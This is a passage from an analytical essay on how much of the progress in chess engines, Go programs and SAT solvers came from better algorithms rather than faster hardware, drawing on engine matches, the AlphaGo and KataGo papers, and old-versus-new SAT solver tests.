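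A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings and a factor of 1,000 is ten, so on a log scale algorithms contributed at most about 36 percent of the gain. Christiano described software progress, measured this way, as several times less important than hardware progress, even though investment in chess software had grown much faster.

He got a very different answer when he asked what it would take to play at the level of 2015. He wrote that old algorithms basically cannot scale up to modern performance, so software looks far more important at that level. The two answers are consistent because each doubling of computing power adds fewer points to an old engine than the one before, and the engine may need an enormous number of doublings to gain the last few hundred points.

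In a reply to Christiano, another commenter illustrated this with a simple formula. Suppose that, leaving out constants, an engine's Elo rating is ln(ln *C*) + *t*, where *C* is compute and *t* is time, and that compute grows as *e*^*t*. The rating is then ln *t* + *t*, which rises at a rate of 1/*t* + 1. The 1/*t* comes from hardware and the 1 from software, so hardware contributes more before *t* = 1 and software contributes more afterwards. The formula is only a guess from the shape of Hippke's graph, but it shows how software can become the main source of progress even if software progress doesn't speed up.

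Christiano preferred the 1995 comparison because he was interested in what would happen if one AI project suddenly pulled far ahead of the others. A chess project with twenty years of additional progress could have beaten the leader of 1995 with one-fiftieth of the compute. He said the ratio would have been much larger against Deep Blue.

### More recent tests

Several people have since run old and new engines against each other, mostly as hobby experiments. Kominek tested five versions of Stockfish, from 1.31 to 16, repeatedly doubling the number of positions searched per move. The largest gain from one doubling was 100 points for version 1.31, 150 for version 5, 229 for version 11 and 319 for version 16, whose largest gain came at very low numbers of positions. In that range, before they neared the ceiling, newer versions gained more from additional compute than old ones.

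Kominek also found a much greater gain from replacing Stockfish 1 with Stockfish 16, at a fixed 65,536 positions per move, than from twenty years of hardware progress, which he took as ten doublings. He acknowledged that fixing the number of positions ignores how well an engine manages its time, and that the work per position had changed by a factor of around two between versions.

In *tests of stockfish1.9.1 against new stockfish with a single core*, another TalkChess thread, Kominek estimated how many positions the 2011 version of Stockfish needed to search per move to match Stockfish 17.1, from 2025. When the new engine searched about 8,000 positions, the old one needed about 4 million, or 500 times as many. At about 33,000, the old one needed about 256 million, or 8,000 times as many. Uri Blass tried similar pairings in *new stockfish with 10n nodes per move against stockfish1.9.1*. He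 found that 10,000 positions for the new engine against 10 million for the old one looked like an interesting match, but he had played too few games to say which side was stronger.

In May 2025 a tester known as EvilNalu slowed Stockfish 17.1 until it no longer played better than the best humans. According to Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess* (2025), the engine ran on a Raspberry Pi Zero W, whose processor is roughly that of a fifteen-year-old budget phone, and searched 2,200 positions per second. At that speed it still easily beat Fritz Bahrain, which drew a match with world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2002, even though Fritz searched about 3.5 million positions per second.

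EvilNalu then slowed the Raspberry Pi and gave Stockfish 17.1 much less time than its opponent, Stockfish 1.0. He estimated Stockfish 1.0's rating in these conditions at 2,850. Searching the equivalent of 50 positions per second at a normal tournament pace, Stockfish 17.1 scored 36 points in 100 games, which suggests a rating of about 2,750. With 100 positions per second it scored 59½, which suggests about 2,900. Stockfish 1.0 was searching about 1.8 million positions per second, so it needed between 17,000 and 34,000 times as many positions to play about equally well.

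The experiments with a measured break-even point give these ratios:

| Old engine | New engine | Budget of the new engine | What the old engine needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shredder 6 (2002) | Komodo 8 (2014) | 64,000 positions per move | 80 times the time | Laskos |
| Stockfish 3 (2013) | Stockfish 13 (2021) | blitz games on a modern PC | 32 times the compute | Hippke |
| Stockfish 1.9.1 (2011) | Stockfish 17.1 (2025) | 8,000 positions per move | 500 times the positions | Kominek |
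| Stockfish 1.9.1 (2011) | Stockfish 17.1 (2025) | 33,000 positions per move | 8,000 times the positions | Kominek |
| Stockfish 1.0 (2008) | Stockfish 17.1 (2025) | 50–100 positions per second | 17,000–34,000 times the positions | Chess Engines Diary |

Comparing engines by the number of positions they search somewhat overstates the advantage of newer engines, because they spend more time on each position. On EvilNalu's computers, Stockfish 17.1 searched about 35 percent as many positions per second as Stockfish 6. Correcting for this two- or threefold difference in speed would still leave very large differences between the engines.

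Other matches give only a lower bound on the gain from better programs. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, played Komodo on a smartphone against Shredder 10, a 2006 engine, on a desktop computer about 50 times faster, and Komodo won 5–1. In the 2025 TalkChess thread, Roman Zhukov posted the result of a match on 2020 hardware between Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, and a 2020 version of Stockfish without a neural network. Fruit had 1,000 times as much thinking time and still lost heavily, according to another member's description.

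### Neural networks and the compute spent before the game

Stockfish 12, released in 2020, was the first official version to use an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE. Nasu had introduced the technique in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can update its earlier calculation instead of recalculating from scratch. This makes the network fast enough to evaluate millions of positions per second on an ordinary processor.

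*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of how better engines affected human chess, puts Stockfish 12 roughly 130 Elo points above Stockfish 11. Meloni (2021), in *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, compared Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation with the new one and found the new one about 100 points stronger when both searched 64 million positions per move. The gap was only 50 to 60 points when both had the same time, because the handwritten evaluation ran about twice as fast.

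The network also raises the problem that Christiano saw in opening books and endgame tables. Developers must train it on large numbers of positions before it can be used, and a test that gives both engines the same thinking time doesn't count this compute.

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source engine based on the ideas of DeepMind's AlphaZero, is an extreme example. Its large network learned chess by playing against itself. Meloni found that Lc0 played above 2,200 Elo when it evaluated one position per move, with no look-ahead. It needed almost no compute during the game because it had used so much in training. It would not have suited old computers, though. Hippke estimated that Lc0 would reach about 3,000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium, and that Stockfish 8 could do the same with about half the compute.

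More training does not always bring steady gains. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a self-taught engine trained on limited compute. The engine's strength levelled off about 400 Elo points below the upper end of a scale based on Stockfish 13, whether it searched 64 or 400 times per move. Its developers expected further training of the same kind to add only tens of points. They proposed comparing, at equal compute, the effects of larger networks, more search during the training games, and fresher or more varied training data.

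Developers used a lot of compute before neural networks too, because they test changes by playing games. In December 2025 a Stockfish contributor adjusted how far the engine shortens its search of certain moves. The change passed a test of 141,120 games, with 36,860 wins and 36,390 losses (NextChessMove, *Dev Builds » 20251228-1355*, 2025). That is a gain of about one Elo point, too small to detect in a few hundred games. Much of Stockfish's progress comes from accumulating small gains like this one. Volunteers donate the processor time for these tests.

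Kominek described the Stockfish project's resources as "effectively a supercomputer cluster" that its developers use to write software for desktops, laptops and phones. He argued that Stockfish in its present form would not exist if its developers had only had phones, and that nobody can fully separate what hardware and software each contributed. Earlier in the thread, Ronald de Man had argued that programmers could now beat the old engines on the machines those engines ran on by optimising the parameters of the best one, and that this would be software progress. Srdja Matovic answered that such tuning is possible only with plenty of hardware. De Man then accepted that there was no evidence that today's programmers would have written stronger engines in the 1980s.

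De Man's and Matovic's points are both reasonable, but they apply to different questions. The tuned engine is better software if a forecaster wants to know how much a finished program can do on a given computer. But part of the improvement is due to hardware if the question is how much progress is possible with no additional compute, because researchers could not have found that part without the extra machines.

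Memory raises a similar difficulty. Christopher Whittington, a veteran chess programmer, argued in the thread that NNUE and several of Stockfish's other techniques depend on large memories. He guessed that software progress independent of hardware was real but not very large. Another programmer replied that he had fit NNUE into 320 kilobytes of memory, and Zhukov pointed to a neural-network engine that compresses to less than 64 kilobytes. Small networks might therefore have run on 1990s PCs, even if Stockfish's could not.

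The chess computers of the 1980s and early 1990s would provide a stricter test. The Mephisto Nigel Short, one of the strongest with an 8-bit processor, ran at 5 MHz, had about 8 kilobytes of working memory and reached a rating of 1,950. Thorsten Czub, who started the argument, doubted that modern programmers could do better on the same machine. Blass guessed that they could add at least 200 points but that nobody would do the work without pay. Whittington suggested a simpler test, which was to cut Stockfish 11 down to 64 kilobytes, slow it to the equivalent of 8 MHz and retune it on modern computers. He said he would still bet on Stockfish.

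## How much of the progress in computer Go came from better programs?

Chess programmers have improved alpha-beta search step by step for decades. Go programmers instead changed their basic method twice, adopting Monte Carlo tree search in the mid-2000s and adding deep neural networks about ten years later. The evidence from before neural networks is too poor to estimate reliably how much of the progress came from better algorithms. The later evidence includes controlled experiments in which better algorithms brought large gains on fixed hardware, but developers were also using far more compute by then.

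### Why Go resisted the methods that worked in chess

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A weaker player can receive a handicap of several stones, placed before the game begins. Amateur ranks rise from around 30 kyu to 1 kyu, then continue upwards from 1 dan. A difference of one rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, so Go players often measure strength in stones.

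A Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess, according to Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. Even at its most efficient, alpha-beta search does about 16 times as much work for each extra level of depth in Go, compared with about six times as much in chess. The computation that lets a chess program search ten levels deep would let a Go program search only six or seven.

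Go programs also lacked a good way to score the positions where the search stopped. A chess program can get a rough score by counting the pieces. In Go all the stones are alike, and whether a group of them survives may depend on moves far in the future.

### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Monte Carlo tree search avoids the scoring problem by playing games to the end, because a finished game of Go is easy to score. The program starts with only the current position in its tree and repeats these steps thousands of times:

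1. **Selection.** It moves down the tree, at each position choosing the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the move's average result so far. The other is a bonus that shrinks as the program tries the move more often, so that it keeps testing neglected moves.
2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds it.
3. **Playout.** It finishes the game from there with quick, partly random moves for both sides and notes who won.
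4. **Backup.** It adds the result to the average of every move on the path it took.

The program then plays the move it has tried most often. A single playout gives very little information about a position, but the averages become more accurate with more playouts, and the program increasingly concentrates them on promising moves. Programmers later trained simple move predictors on expert games to narrow the search and improve the playouts. The best programs of this kind reached strong amateur level.

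### Grace's evidence to 2013

Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Her longest competition record came from the Ing Cup, a computer Go tournament that ran until 2000. Its winner played a challenge match against young trainee professionals, with larger prizes for winning with smaller handicaps. Progress was a little under a stone a year, but uneven. The record handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and did not change in three other years.

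For later years, Grace used KGS, an internet Go server that ranks programs by their games against people. Zen19, a version of the leading program Zen, gained close to one dan a year between 2009 and 2013. Estimates by a Go programmer and the wiki Sensei's Library extended the record back to the 1980s, but the programmer warned that the early figures were poor because programs rarely played in human tournaments.

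To estimate what faster hardware contributed, Grace looked at tests in which a program played with different numbers of playouts per move. A 2008 project tested MoGo, then one of the best programs, and FatMan, a much weaker one. Each doubling of playouts added about 100 Elo points, though the gain shrank as playouts increased. A 2011 test of Pachi also found diminishing gains, and Pachi gained less from clusters of computers without fast shared memory than from a single machine.

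Grace concluded that these gains were consistent with hardware accounting for around half of the progress. She did not show a calculation, but the figure follows if a stone is worth about 100 Elo points and computers double in speed every two years. Hardware would then supply 50 of the 100 points gained each year. Silver, Huang and colleagues equated one amateur dan on KGS with about 230 points, in which case hardware would supply only 50 of 230 points, or a little over a fifth. A stone is probably worth fewer points among weaker players, because their results are less consistent, so neither conversion is likely to hold for all thirty years.

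The bigger problem is that nobody knows how much compute the programs had. Grace could not readily find the hardware or time limits for the Ing challenges. On KGS, programmers could use any machine and tended to use more powerful ones for important tournaments. If they had doubled their compute every year, by buying more processors as well as faster ones, hardware would account for 100 of the 230 points, or 43 percent, though part of that would reflect higher spending rather than better hardware.

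The gain from each doubling of computing power is also uncertain. Grace's estimate comes from programs that used Monte Carlo playouts, but Go programs worked differently for most of the three decades. There is little reason to assume that programs from the 1980s and 1990s would have gained 100 points from each doubling. Grace's figure is best read as a rough guess that hardware and algorithms both mattered.

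### What AlphaGo changed

DeepMind's AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with two deep neural networks. The policy network estimates which moves are worth considering, and the value network estimates who will win from a given position.

DeepMind first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from KGS games. It predicted the expert's move 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier system. DeepMind then had the network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to favour moves that led to wins. Without any search, the resulting network won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, which played 100,000 simulated games per move. The best previous network trained only on human games had won 11 percent of its games against Pachi.

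The value network learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. It was almost as accurate as averaging many playouts by the improved policy network but needed 15,000 times less computation.

AlphaGo's selection bonus for a move is proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the probability the policy network gives the move and *N* is how often the search has already tried it. For a move with a probability of 0.3 that has been tried 90 times, this ratio is about 0.003. For a move with a probability of 0.2 that has been tried nine times, it is 0.02, so the bonus is about six times as large. AlphaGo scores each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout.

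On a single machine with 48 processors and eight GPUs, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It also gave Crazy Stone, one of the strongest commercial programs, a four-stone handicap, equal to about four years of progress at the earlier rate, and won 77 percent of those games. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, and in March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

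These results reflect differences in both algorithms and hardware. AlphaGo and its opponents had equal time per move, but not necessarily equal compute. Most earlier Go programs were also written by one or two people or a university group, whereas the AlphaGo paper has twenty authors and a large company behind it.

DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. It learned entirely from games against itself, starting from random play, and replaced the two networks with one. It also dropped the playouts and relied on the network to evaluate positions. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, compared the versions at five seconds per move. (TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.)

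| Program | Elo rating | Chips used during play |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network reached an Elo rating of 3,055, close to that of AlphaGo Fan, which ran on 176 GPUs. An earlier version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for three days, beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 using a twelfth as many chips.

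This gain required a great deal of compute to train AlphaGo Zero. In its first three days of training, the program played 4.9 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulations for each move. If a game lasts about 150 moves, the network had to evaluate more than a trillion positions.

### Less compute for the same strength

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used almost the same method for Go, chess and shogi. Hernandez and Brown estimated that it needed eight times less compute than AlphaGo Zero to reach the same strength at Go. They started from an earlier OpenAI estimate that AlphaZero's whole training run used 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so they multiplied 4.4 by 700,000/390,000 and got 7.9.

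The estimate is rough, and the size of the saving depends on which training run is used. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) confirms the 700,000 steps and describes 34 hours of Go training with 5,000 TPUs generating games. That is about 19 TPU-years, but the paper gives no total in operations. Wu, the developer of a later program, counted about 41 TPU-years for the run in the 2018 journal version.

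The rate of improvement is even less certain. Hernandez and Brown put the time taken for the improvement at about one year, which gives a halving time of four months. But DeepMind published the AlphaZero preprint only two months after announcing AlphaGo Zero. Hernandez and Brown cautioned that the gain came from one group over a short time, and they did not have enough information to compare AlphaZero with AlphaGo Lee.

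*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compared KataGo, a free program, with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. Facebook trained ELF on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed ELF after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years. Both projects used the same model of GPU, so faster chips cannot explain the roughly 50-fold difference in GPU time.

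Wu tested the finished programs against each other on one GPU. KataGo won 239 of 400 games when both programs ran 1,600 playouts per move, and 254 of 400 when both had 7.5 seconds per move. He also compared the computation used in training by counting how often each program ran its network, weighted by the network's size, and again found a factor of about 50.

The factor is smaller when KataGo is compared with Leela Zero, a volunteer project that trained over several years and did not have to play its games quickly on thousands of GPUs at once. Wu estimated that KataGo was about ten times more efficient, although the comparison favoured Leela Zero, whose final network had twice as many layers. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, a tenfold gain in efficiency equals almost seven years of hardware progress, and a 50-fold gain equals about eleven.

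Wu then trained versions of KataGo for about two days each, leaving out one technique at a time. Researchers call this an ablation.

| Technique left out | What it does | Extra training time needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Varying search length | Searches thoroughly on a quarter of moves and briefly on the rest | 1.37 times |
| Forced playouts with pruning | Makes the search try unusual moves, then removes the wasted tries from the training data | 1.25 times |
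| Global pooling | Lets the network use information from the whole board at once | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | Gives the network an extra learning task | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the score and who owns each point | Shows the network which part of the board it misjudged | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | Supplies facts such as which stones are close to capture | 1.55 times |

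The search-length technique addresses a conflict in AlphaZero's training. Each game yields only one result, so training the value estimate requires many quick games, but training the choice of moves requires careful searches. KataGo gets most of the benefit of both by searching carefully for only some moves.

The factors multiply to about 9.1, which leaves a factor of more than five unexplained. Wu thought that the short ablation runs probably understated the gains and that differences in infrastructure and implementation explained some of the rest. Multiplying them also assumes that each technique helps equally whether or not the others are present. Some of the gains may not carry over to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* treats KataGo as its closest precedent but cautions that chess may need a different split of compute between playing more games and searching more positions.

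People still used more compute after training became more efficient. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training of KataGo's later, stronger networks at over 15,000 GPU-days, compared with 513 for the original run.

### Did hardware or new ideas make neural networks practical?

One view is that neural networks became useful because computers became fast enough, and that the ideas already existed. The AI researcher Yann LeCun came close to this view in a 2013 email that Grace quoted, which explained why a neural network had won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin the year before. He wrote that the winners had used his "good old convolutional net" with a few tricks, and owed their success to "a ridiculously efficient implementation on GPUs".

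Some of the progress from better Go programs depended on faster hardware. AlphaGo's policy network took three milliseconds to choose a move, while the simple model it used for playouts took two microseconds. A computer of the 1990s could hardly have trained such a network, let alone searched with it. Much of the computing power also came from higher spending, since using 5,000 TPUs takes a large budget as well as better chips.

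Ablations in the AlphaGo paper show that new ideas mattered a great deal once the hardware existed. On a single machine, the version that combined the value network with playouts won at least 95 percent of its games against versions that used only one of them, a gain of more than 500 Elo points. A version with 176 GPUs instead of 8, and with the number of CPUs increased by a similar factor, won 77 percent of its games against the single-machine version, a gain of about 210 points.

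Silver and colleagues ran a more direct test while developing AlphaGo Zero. They trained four networks on the same self-play games, using either AlphaGo Lee's design or the newer residual design, and either separate or combined policy and value networks. The residual design added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added around another 600. The researchers attributed part of the second gain to faster computation, but more of it to the combined network learning features useful for both tasks.

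These experiments cannot rule out an important role for hardware, because nobody ran them on old machines. The four networks were trained on games that AlphaGo Zero had already generated in three days of heavy computation. In Wu's tests, global pooling, forced playouts and predicting the opponent's reply all helped little early in training and more later. These techniques seem to help more with more compute, so part of the gain comes from an interaction between algorithms and hardware.

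Hernandez and Brown guessed that reaching AlphaGo's level by scaling up DQN, a 2013 method that learned to play Atari video games, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute, or more. Nobody has tested the guess, but it shows why savings measured after a program first reaches a new level may miss much of the algorithmic progress that got it there.

If chip speed doubles every two years, chips from ten years earlier are 32 times slower. On such chips, KataGo's original run would have taken roughly 45 chip-years, less than the 74 GPU-years Facebook used for ELF. With the ideas of 2019, a large company might therefore have trained a very strong Go program years before AlphaGo, assuming that the older chips had enough memory and could run the network efficiently.

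## Have SAT solvers gained more from algorithms or from faster computers?

Researchers have tested old and new SAT solvers on both old and new computers. New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. But more than half of the total gain appeared only when new solvers ran on the new computer, so the answer depends on how that part of the gain is divided between algorithms and hardware.

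### What SAT solvers are for

A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, because 100 variables have about 10³⁰ combinations.

Engineers use SAT solvers to verify software and to check that two circuits behave identically. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) also lists finding compatible versions of software packages and solving combinatorial problems in mathematics. One tool can serve all these purposes because SAT is NP-complete, as Stephen Cook proved in 1971, so a computer can efficiently translate any problem whose solutions are quick to check into a SAT formula. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula, but formulas from real applications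 are usually much easier than the worst cases, and modern solvers can handle some with millions of variables.

### How DPLL and clause learning work

A solver takes the formula as a list of clauses, all of which must hold. Each clause is a set of conditions joined by "or". Here is a small example with four variables:

1. *a* or *b*
2. not *b*, or *c*
3. not *b*, or not *c*
4. *b* or *d*
5. not *a*, or *b*, or not *d*

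The classic search method is DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed it in the early 1960s. It guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. If every condition in a clause but one is false, the remaining condition must be true. When the search reaches a contradiction, it goes back and tries the other value of the last guess. On the example, it might proceed like this:

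- It guesses that *a* is true, from which nothing follows, and then that *b* is true. Clause 2 now requires *c* to be true and clause 3 requires it to be false, which is a contradiction.
- It changes *b* to false. Clause 4 requires *d* to be true and clause 5 requires it to be false, which is another contradiction.
- It changes *a* to false. Clause 1 requires *b* to be true, and clauses 2 and 3 contradict each other again.

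The formula therefore has no solution. But the last step repeated the work of the first one, because the contradiction between clauses 2 and 3 did not depend on the value of *a*.

Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) avoids this repetition. After the first contradiction, the solver traces its cause, finds that setting *b* to true is enough to produce it, and adds "not *b*" to the list as a new clause. It can then drop its guess about *a*. With *b* false, clause 1 makes *a* true, and clauses 4 and 5 contradict each other. The solver reaches the answer without trying *a* as false. In a formula with thousands of variables, one learned clause can prevent a huge number of repeated failures.

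João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced clause learning in a solver called Grasp in 1996. In 2001, a solver called Chaff made clause learning much faster. One of Chaff's techniques, watched literals, lets the solver ignore a clause until one of two chosen conditions in the clause becomes false.

Faster hardware is of limited use when search time grows exponentially. If each extra variable doubles the work, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time.

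### Grace's competition data

The SAT Competition has taken place every year or two since 2002. The organisers run all the entries on the same machines and publish the times. Grace used the results from 2007, 2009 and 2011. She found 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions and that at least one entrant had solved. For each problem she compared the fastest time in one competition with the fastest time in the next, regardless of which solvers achieved them.

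On average, the best time fell by 35 percent over two years, or 19 percent a year. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, it cuts solving time by 29 percent a year. On a log scale, the solvers were therefore improving about 62 percent as fast as hardware. The pace differed a great deal between periods and between easy and hard problems:

| Problems | Annual fall in solving time | Pace relative to hardware |
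|---|---|---|
| All 189 | 19% | 62% |
| 2007 to 2009 | 13% | 42% |
| 2009 to 2011 | 36% | 129% |
| Under 1 second at first | 9% | 27% |
| 1 to 100 seconds at first | 14% | 43% |
| Over 100 seconds at first | 24% | 79% |

The gains of 5 to 15 percent a year that Grace's summary gives for SAT solvers do not match her tables, and she does not explain the difference. At 19 percent a year, SAT progress falls within her overall range of 50 to 100 percent of hardware progress instead of below it.

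The gains from 2007 to 2009 came entirely from software, because the organisers used the same machines both times. In 2011 they switched to machines with newer processors, 32 GB of memory instead of 2 GB, four times as much cache and a slightly slower clock. The 36 percent therefore includes some hardware progress, but Grace doubted that the new machines could explain the whole difference between the periods.

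Her averaging method probably understates progress. It compares each problem's later time with its earlier one, so it gives too much weight to problems that a solver happened to finish unusually quickly the first time. But the organisers publish the problems, and developers may have tuned their solvers to the reused ones. Grace could check this with randomly generated formulas, because the organisers create new ones for each competition. Solving times for these fell by 12 percent a year at the 25th percentile of difficulty and by 29 percent at the 75th. These figures lie on either side of 19 percent, so tuning to familiar problems probably had little effect.

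### Marques-Silva's records

Marques-Silva collected solving times that show far faster progress. One formula took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a 16,000-fold speedup. It is unclear which computers he used, but no hardware improved nearly that much in two years.

He also compared solvers from different years on nine formulas. Grasp took 35 seconds on one that the 1994 solver could not finish in 1,800 seconds. Chaff solved the same formula in 0.35 seconds and MiniSat, another solver with clause learning, in 0.11 seconds. PicoSAT, from 2008, took 0.68 seconds, longer than Chaff or MiniSat. Two of the nine formulas were too hard for any solver to finish in the time allowed.

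Marques-Silva's first collection shows much more progress than Grace's competition data, partly because he chose its formulas to illustrate how fast SAT solvers had improved. His records also begin just before clause learning was introduced, while hers begin more than ten years after it. Most of his largest gains came early, often when a solver went from running out of time on a formula to solving it quickly. These gains are good evidence that a new method can bring enormous speedups on suitable problems, but weak evidence of how much solvers improved on a typical problem.

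### The time-leap test

Fichte and colleagues used a computer from 1999 with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor and a computer from 2019 with a 3 GHz Xeon. Their old solvers were Grasp (1996), zChaff (2001) and siege (2003). Their new ones were Glucose (2016), CaDiCaL (2019) and MapleSat (2019). Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. This is how many problems the best solver in each group solved:

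| | Machine from 1999 | Machine from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Best old solver | 73 (Grasp) | 93 (siege) |
| Best new solver | 106 (Glucose) | 195 (MapleSat) |

The old solvers solved 73 problems on the old machine, and the new solvers solved 195 on the new one, a gain of 122. Better algorithms alone added 33 and faster hardware alone added 20. The remaining 69 came from the interaction of the two. Algorithms account for 27 percent of the gain if the interaction is credited to hardware and 84 percent if it is credited to algorithms. The average of the two figures is 55 percent.

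Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had been at least as important as hardware, because the new solvers on the old machine slightly outperformed the old solvers on the new one. They also counted the problems that at least one of the three solvers in a group could solve, and the total was 124 for both combinations. On this measure, new algorithms alone and new hardware alone each added 37 problems, and combining them added 37 more than the sum of their separate gains.

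The best solver was a different program in each of the four cases, so the comparison does not follow any one program from the old machine to the new one. Comparing fixed pairs of solvers changes the split considerably:

| Solvers compared | Algorithms alone | Hardware alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in each case | 33 | 20 | 69 |
| Any solver in the group | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Grasp and MapleSat | 4 | 3 | 115 |
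| siege and Glucose | 69 | 56 | 26 |
| Knuth's DPLL and CDCL programs | 25 | −2 | 69 |

Algorithms alone did at least as well as hardware alone in all these comparisons, but hardware does better for some other choices of solver. Replacing siege with MapleSat on the old machine would have solved 40 more problems, while moving siege to the new machine solved 56 more.

The last row of the table gives the cleanest comparison of methods. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote his own DPLL and CDCL programs in a uniform style and without special hardware tricks, so differences between them mostly reflect the algorithms. His plain DPLL program solved six problems on the old machine and four on the new one, while his CDCL program went from 31 to 98. Twenty years of hardware progress therefore helped only the newer method, CDCL.

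Clause learning alone does not guarantee such a gain. Grasp already had it but solved only three more problems on the new machine, while siege solved 56 more. Among the three modern solvers, MapleSat was the best on the new machine but the worst on the old one, where it solved 77 problems to Glucose's 106. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for this, but they suspected that MapleSat's data structures, its rules for learning clauses and restarting the search, and its tuning for modern processors all played a part.

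### What the 69 problems depend on

MapleSat left only five of the 200 problems unsolved on the new machine, so there was little room to measure further gains. Harder problems might have shown an even larger interaction between better solvers and faster hardware. The limited room also obscures differences between the modern solvers, which solved 188 to 195 problems on the new machine but 77 to 106 on the old one.

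The number of solved problems also does not rise evenly with speed. The set's problems were chosen to follow a bell curve of difficulty, so most are of middling difficulty, and a speedup that takes a solver through the middle of the range adds many more solved problems than the same speedup at either end. Two independent speedups could therefore look like an interaction, but a rough calculation suggests that this isn't what happened. If difficulty followed a bell curve on a log scale and the two speedups simply multiplied, the new solvers on the new machine would have solved about 126 problems, not the 195 they did solve. Adding the separate gains of 33 and 20 to the original 73 also gives 126.

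The choice of problems mattered more. Fichte and colleagues first considered problems from a challenge held in 1992 and 1993, but Glucose solved almost all of them in less than a second, so they would have shown little difference between the combinations of solver and machine. Fichte and colleagues instead chose a set from competitions in 2009 and 2012, which was harder but still small enough for the old machine. Researchers had widely used this set to tune solvers, which may have favoured the newer ones.

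Each run could use only 512 MB of memory, because computers from around 2002 rarely had more. The new machine had 128 GB. The results hardly changed when Fichte and colleagues gave some solvers 1 GB, but they had chosen problems that would fit on the old machine. The test therefore doesn't measure the gains from larger memories or, because it uses one processor core, the gains from machines with many cores.

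Fichte and colleagues ran a current version of Linux on both machines and compiled most of the old solvers with modern compilers, which sometimes required changes to the code. Old and new solvers could therefore both benefit from better compilers. The exception was siege, whose source code is lost. They used a copy compiled in 2003, and it still solved more problems on the new machine than any other old solver.

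The comparison left out BerkMin, which the researchers could not get to run. Others later ran it, and it did better than both versions of Chaff on problem sets from 2002 to 2021. The old solvers might have done better on the new machine if BerkMin had been included.

Their cut-off date had a much larger effect. They left MiniSat out of the old solvers because it was the youngest of them, but they did test its 2008 version, which solved 84 problems on the old machine and 178 on the new one. If that version had counted as an old solver, old software on new hardware would have solved more problems than new software on old hardware, by 178 to 106. On the new machine, the 2008 MiniSat solved 85 more problems than siege, which was five years older. The next eleven years added only 17, though the gain could not have exceeded 22 because the test had only 200 problems.

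### Solvers since 2008

In 2019 Marques-Silva argued that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in nearly two decades, and Sakallah made the same claim in 2023. Biere, Fleury and colleagues set out to refute it in *The SAT Museum* (2023). They collected 24 solvers released between 1992 and 2022, most of them competition winners, and repaired the old code. They then ran all the solvers on the same type of computer from 2016, using six sets of competition problems and a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem.

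Newer solvers generally solved more problems on all six sets, including the one from 2002. Progress was slow in most years, with larger jumps every three to five years. One jump came around 2006, when solvers began to simplify formulas before searching. The 2008 version of MiniSat combined this step with clause learning, which probably helps explain its strong result in the time-leap test. Because the test machine was fairly modern, these gains include any interaction between algorithms and hardware, and the solvers might have compared differently on a 1990s computer.

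The researchers acknowledged that they all had a stake in the SAT Competition as organisers or participants. They also noted that developers tune new solvers on past competition problems, which gives them an advantage over older solvers on those problems. They thought this was unlikely to explain the gains on the 2002 set.

The gains do not carry over to every use of SAT solvers. Some tasks require solving a long series of related formulas. One is satisfying as many clauses as possible when they cannot all be satisfied. In an earlier comparison on this task, competition winners from 2016 to 2020 were no better than MiniSat, except on two families of problems. Another study, however, found a large improvement using a newer solver on a different task of this kind.

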